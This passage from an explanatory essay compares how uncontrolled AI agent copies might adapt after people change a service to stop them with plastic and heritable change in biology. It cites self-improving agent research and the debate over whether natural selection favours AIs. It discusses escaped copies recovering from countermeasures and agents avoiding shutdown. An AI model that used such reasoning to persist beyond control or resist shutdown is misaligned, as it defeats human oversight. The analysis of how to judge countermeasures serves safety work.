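On the task of predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, the median test score rose from 0 to 71%, although it started at zero only because the first agent gave its answers in the wrong format. The median stayed at zero when the improvement procedure could not change. The evolved procedures again produced better agents when the researchers moved them to another task, grading mathematics solutions. These lineages therefore inherited some evolvability. But a Darwin Gödel Machine that the researchers had adapted by hand to the paper-acceptance task scored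 59%, and the difference from 71% was not statistically significant.

Neither experiment tested agents after a sudden change, since the tasks and scoring rules stayed the same. A run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks. Results also depend on the model. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) reports that three downloadable models, including the powerful DeepSeek V4 Pro, produced only empty or broken changes when they ran the *Hyperagents* software. Uncontrolled copies would probably have to use downloadable models, so this channel may be less useful to them than the published gains suggest. However, the Darwin Gödel Machine improved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so the failures may reflect a poor fit between those models and the software more than a lack of general ability.

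An agent can also change its scaffold during a task. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which builds new tools for itself while working on a software problem. These tools are heritable only if later copies receive them.

### How copying differs from biological reproduction

An AI agent, unlike an animal, can be copied in the middle of a task, together with everything in its context. If an agent had just worked out how a changed service behaved, every copy made from it at that moment would start with that information. The copies would inherit an adjustment the original made during its lifetime, without anyone writing a note or changing the weights.

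This would help only if the context was right. A copy made just before the change would inherit a long record of the old service working normally. In Xu and colleagues' tests, outdated experience did the most damage when it was still in the conversation, so copies made mid-task might react worse to a change than copies that started afresh, unless the original had already noticed the change.

A useful change can also spread among agents without passing from parent to offspring. If one animal in 10,000 has a mutation that gives it 10% more offspring than the others, selection takes about 97 generations to spread the mutation to half the population. But if 10,000 agents read the same prompt or notes, one edit to that text reaches each agent the next time it reads the text.

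But merging many agents' lessons into such an edit is difficult. *Combee* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that work in parallel and update one shared set of written advice. On a financial reasoning task, accuracy was 87% when the model that maintained the advice handled one agent's lessons at a time. When it merged the lessons of 100 agents at once, accuracy fell to 72.5%, and the advice shrank from 264 entries to 21. The text still fitted into the model's context, but the model kept general reminders and dropped the specific instructions that had helped most.

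Combee merges lessons in two stages. For instance, it splits 100 lessons into ten groups of ten, turns each group into an update, and then combines the ten updates. It also puts every lesson in two different groups, so a useful detail has a second chance of being kept. The table shows results on a set of chores with simulated apps.

| How the agents learned | Lessons merged at once | Training time | Average score |
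|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | – | 53.3% |
| Ordinary merging | 1 | 86 minutes | 58.1% |
| Ordinary merging | 10 | 19 minutes | 65.4% |
| Ordinary merging | 40 | 5 minutes | 55.7% |
| Combee | 40 | 7 minutes | 65.8% |

Combee was almost as fast as merging 40 lessons at once, but avoided that method's loss of quality. On a set of command-line tasks, it was over 17 times as fast as learning from one agent at a time, though it scored 35.6% compared with 37.9% for the slower method. The difference was two successes in 87 attempts, which could easily be chance.

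This suggests that uncontrolled copies could spread a solution within minutes through a shared store, if all of them could reach it and their lessons were merged well. Copies without one would have to learn separately. A shared store would also spread mistakes, as when one faulty tool reached every instance in Claude Opus 5's last round of Go.

Identical copies also have the same limits. Suppose each of 1,000 animals has an independent 1% chance of carrying a gene that lets it survive a change. The chance that at least one survives is more than 99.99%. But if there is a 1% chance that a certain model can cope with the change, the chance that any of 1,000 identical copies survives is still 1%, because they all succeed or fail together.

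Real copies would fall somewhere between these extremes. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and copies with different contexts would try different things, so a few might find a solution that most missed. If a successful copy saved what it had done, the solution would become heritable. But this kind of variation doesn't help with a task that the model cannot do at all. A large population of identical agents would therefore gain less from its size than the yeast in high salt did.

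### Changes within and beyond the model's range

A change is within the model's range if a fresh copy can handle it using only what it finds in its context. A renamed command with clear documentation would probably qualify. Most copies would then keep working, and the population would need no heritable change.

If the change is beyond that range, every copy fails however good its cues are, much as an animal does when its plastic response reaches its limit. The population then survives only if some copies have, or can produce, a difference that later copies inherit, such as a new tool, a rewritten scaffold or retrained weights. This is the equivalent of evolutionary rescue. As with the simulated robots, whether inherited lessons help after the next change would depend on how much that change conflicts with the last one and whether the copies can detect it.

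The speed of adaptation matters as much as the ability to adapt. Suppose 10,000 copies lose a service and developing a working scaffold takes two weeks, the length of a Darwin Gödel Machine run. If 20% of the remaining copies stop working each day, about 440 are left after two weeks. If half stop each day, the expected number left is below one. Partial adjustment through the context could slow the decline enough for a slower channel to work, just as plasticity gives a population time to evolve.

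This comparison favors the copies because the Darwin Gödel Machine had steady access to a commercial model, and its researchers provided tests that showed which versions were better. Copies that had lost an important service might have neither. If that service provided the computing power for the model, all the copies that relied on it would stop at once, before they could adapt through any channel.

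### Judging whether a countermeasure has worked

Suppose people try to stop the copies by changing the service, and activity falls sharply but soon returns to its earlier level. The copies may have adjusted through their contexts, or some may never have used the service, so the quick recovery does not show that the lineage has evolved resistance to the change.

If a measure removes 90% of the copies and the rest double every three days, the population returns to its old size in ten days without any heritable change. If only one copy in 10,000 survives because it has inherited a useful difference, recovery at the same rate takes about 40 days. Activity would be barely detectable for much of that time, so a month with little activity would not prove that the measure had worked. The recovery time can suggest whether heritable change was responsible, but cannot prove it, because the doubling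 time and the number of unaffected copies are both uncertain.

Investigators could run copies from before and after the measure in isolation, giving both groups the same changed service and no record of earlier tasks, much as biologists tested water fleas from different periods. If both groups coped equally well, the recovery was probably plastic. If the later copies coped better, investigators could remove their notes, prompt, scaffold and new weights in turn to find out which mattered, as Mirtaheri and colleagues did with an agent's memory and adapter.

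Whether the recovery was plastic or heritable affects what to do next. If it was plastic, the agents have the same limits as before, and a different measure that exceeds those limits could still stop them. Repeating the first measure would achieve little, because any new copy could adjust to it again. If the recovery was heritable, earlier tests of what the agents could survive may be out of date, and a shared store could already have passed the change to copies that never encountered the measure.

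### Whether natural selection describes such agents

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection will shape AI agents. Selection occurs whenever individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. Hendrycks expected AI agents to meet these conditions as companies and armed forces compete to use the most effective ones. Agents that gained influence or avoided being shut down could then become more common, even if nobody wanted those traits.

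The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich objected in *The selfish machine?* (2024) that meeting these minimal conditions is not enough to predict selfish behaviour. They drew on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that a process can be more or less Darwinian. Closer direction by intelligent planners makes a process less like natural selection in the wild. Boudry and Friederich compared AI development to domestication, because developers choose which systems to keep and can favour obedient ones, as breeders did with dogs. But they agreed with Hendrycks that AI systems that escaped human supervision and competed to reproduce could be very dangerous.

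Newer systems partly fit both descriptions. Zhang and colleagues compare the Darwin Gödel Machine to biological evolution because it tries changes without first proving that they will help. But its agents read their own test results before deciding what to change, and the researchers' scoring rule determines which agents are likely to become parents. This is closer to breeding than to natural selection. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, one of the successors described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, also scores an agent partly by how well its descendants perform. A breeder can select for long-term promise in this way, but natural selection favours whatever reproduces best now, even if that leads to extinction later.

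Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated markets came closer to natural selection, because an agent's income determined whether its prompt spread. Accuracy collapsed in one market, which supports Hendrycks's concern that competition can produce traits nobody chose, although the researchers still set the payment rules.

The domestication argument is much weaker for uncontrolled copies because no developer chooses which ones continue. Hendrycks's prediction is still uncertain, because selection cannot act on identical copies, and if all the copies read one shared store, a single edit can change them faster than selection could. Natural selection would describe the copies best if they were separate, differed in what they passed on, and multiplied at different rates because of those differences. Traits that helped them copy themselves would then tend to spread, regardless of what the original developer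 had intended.
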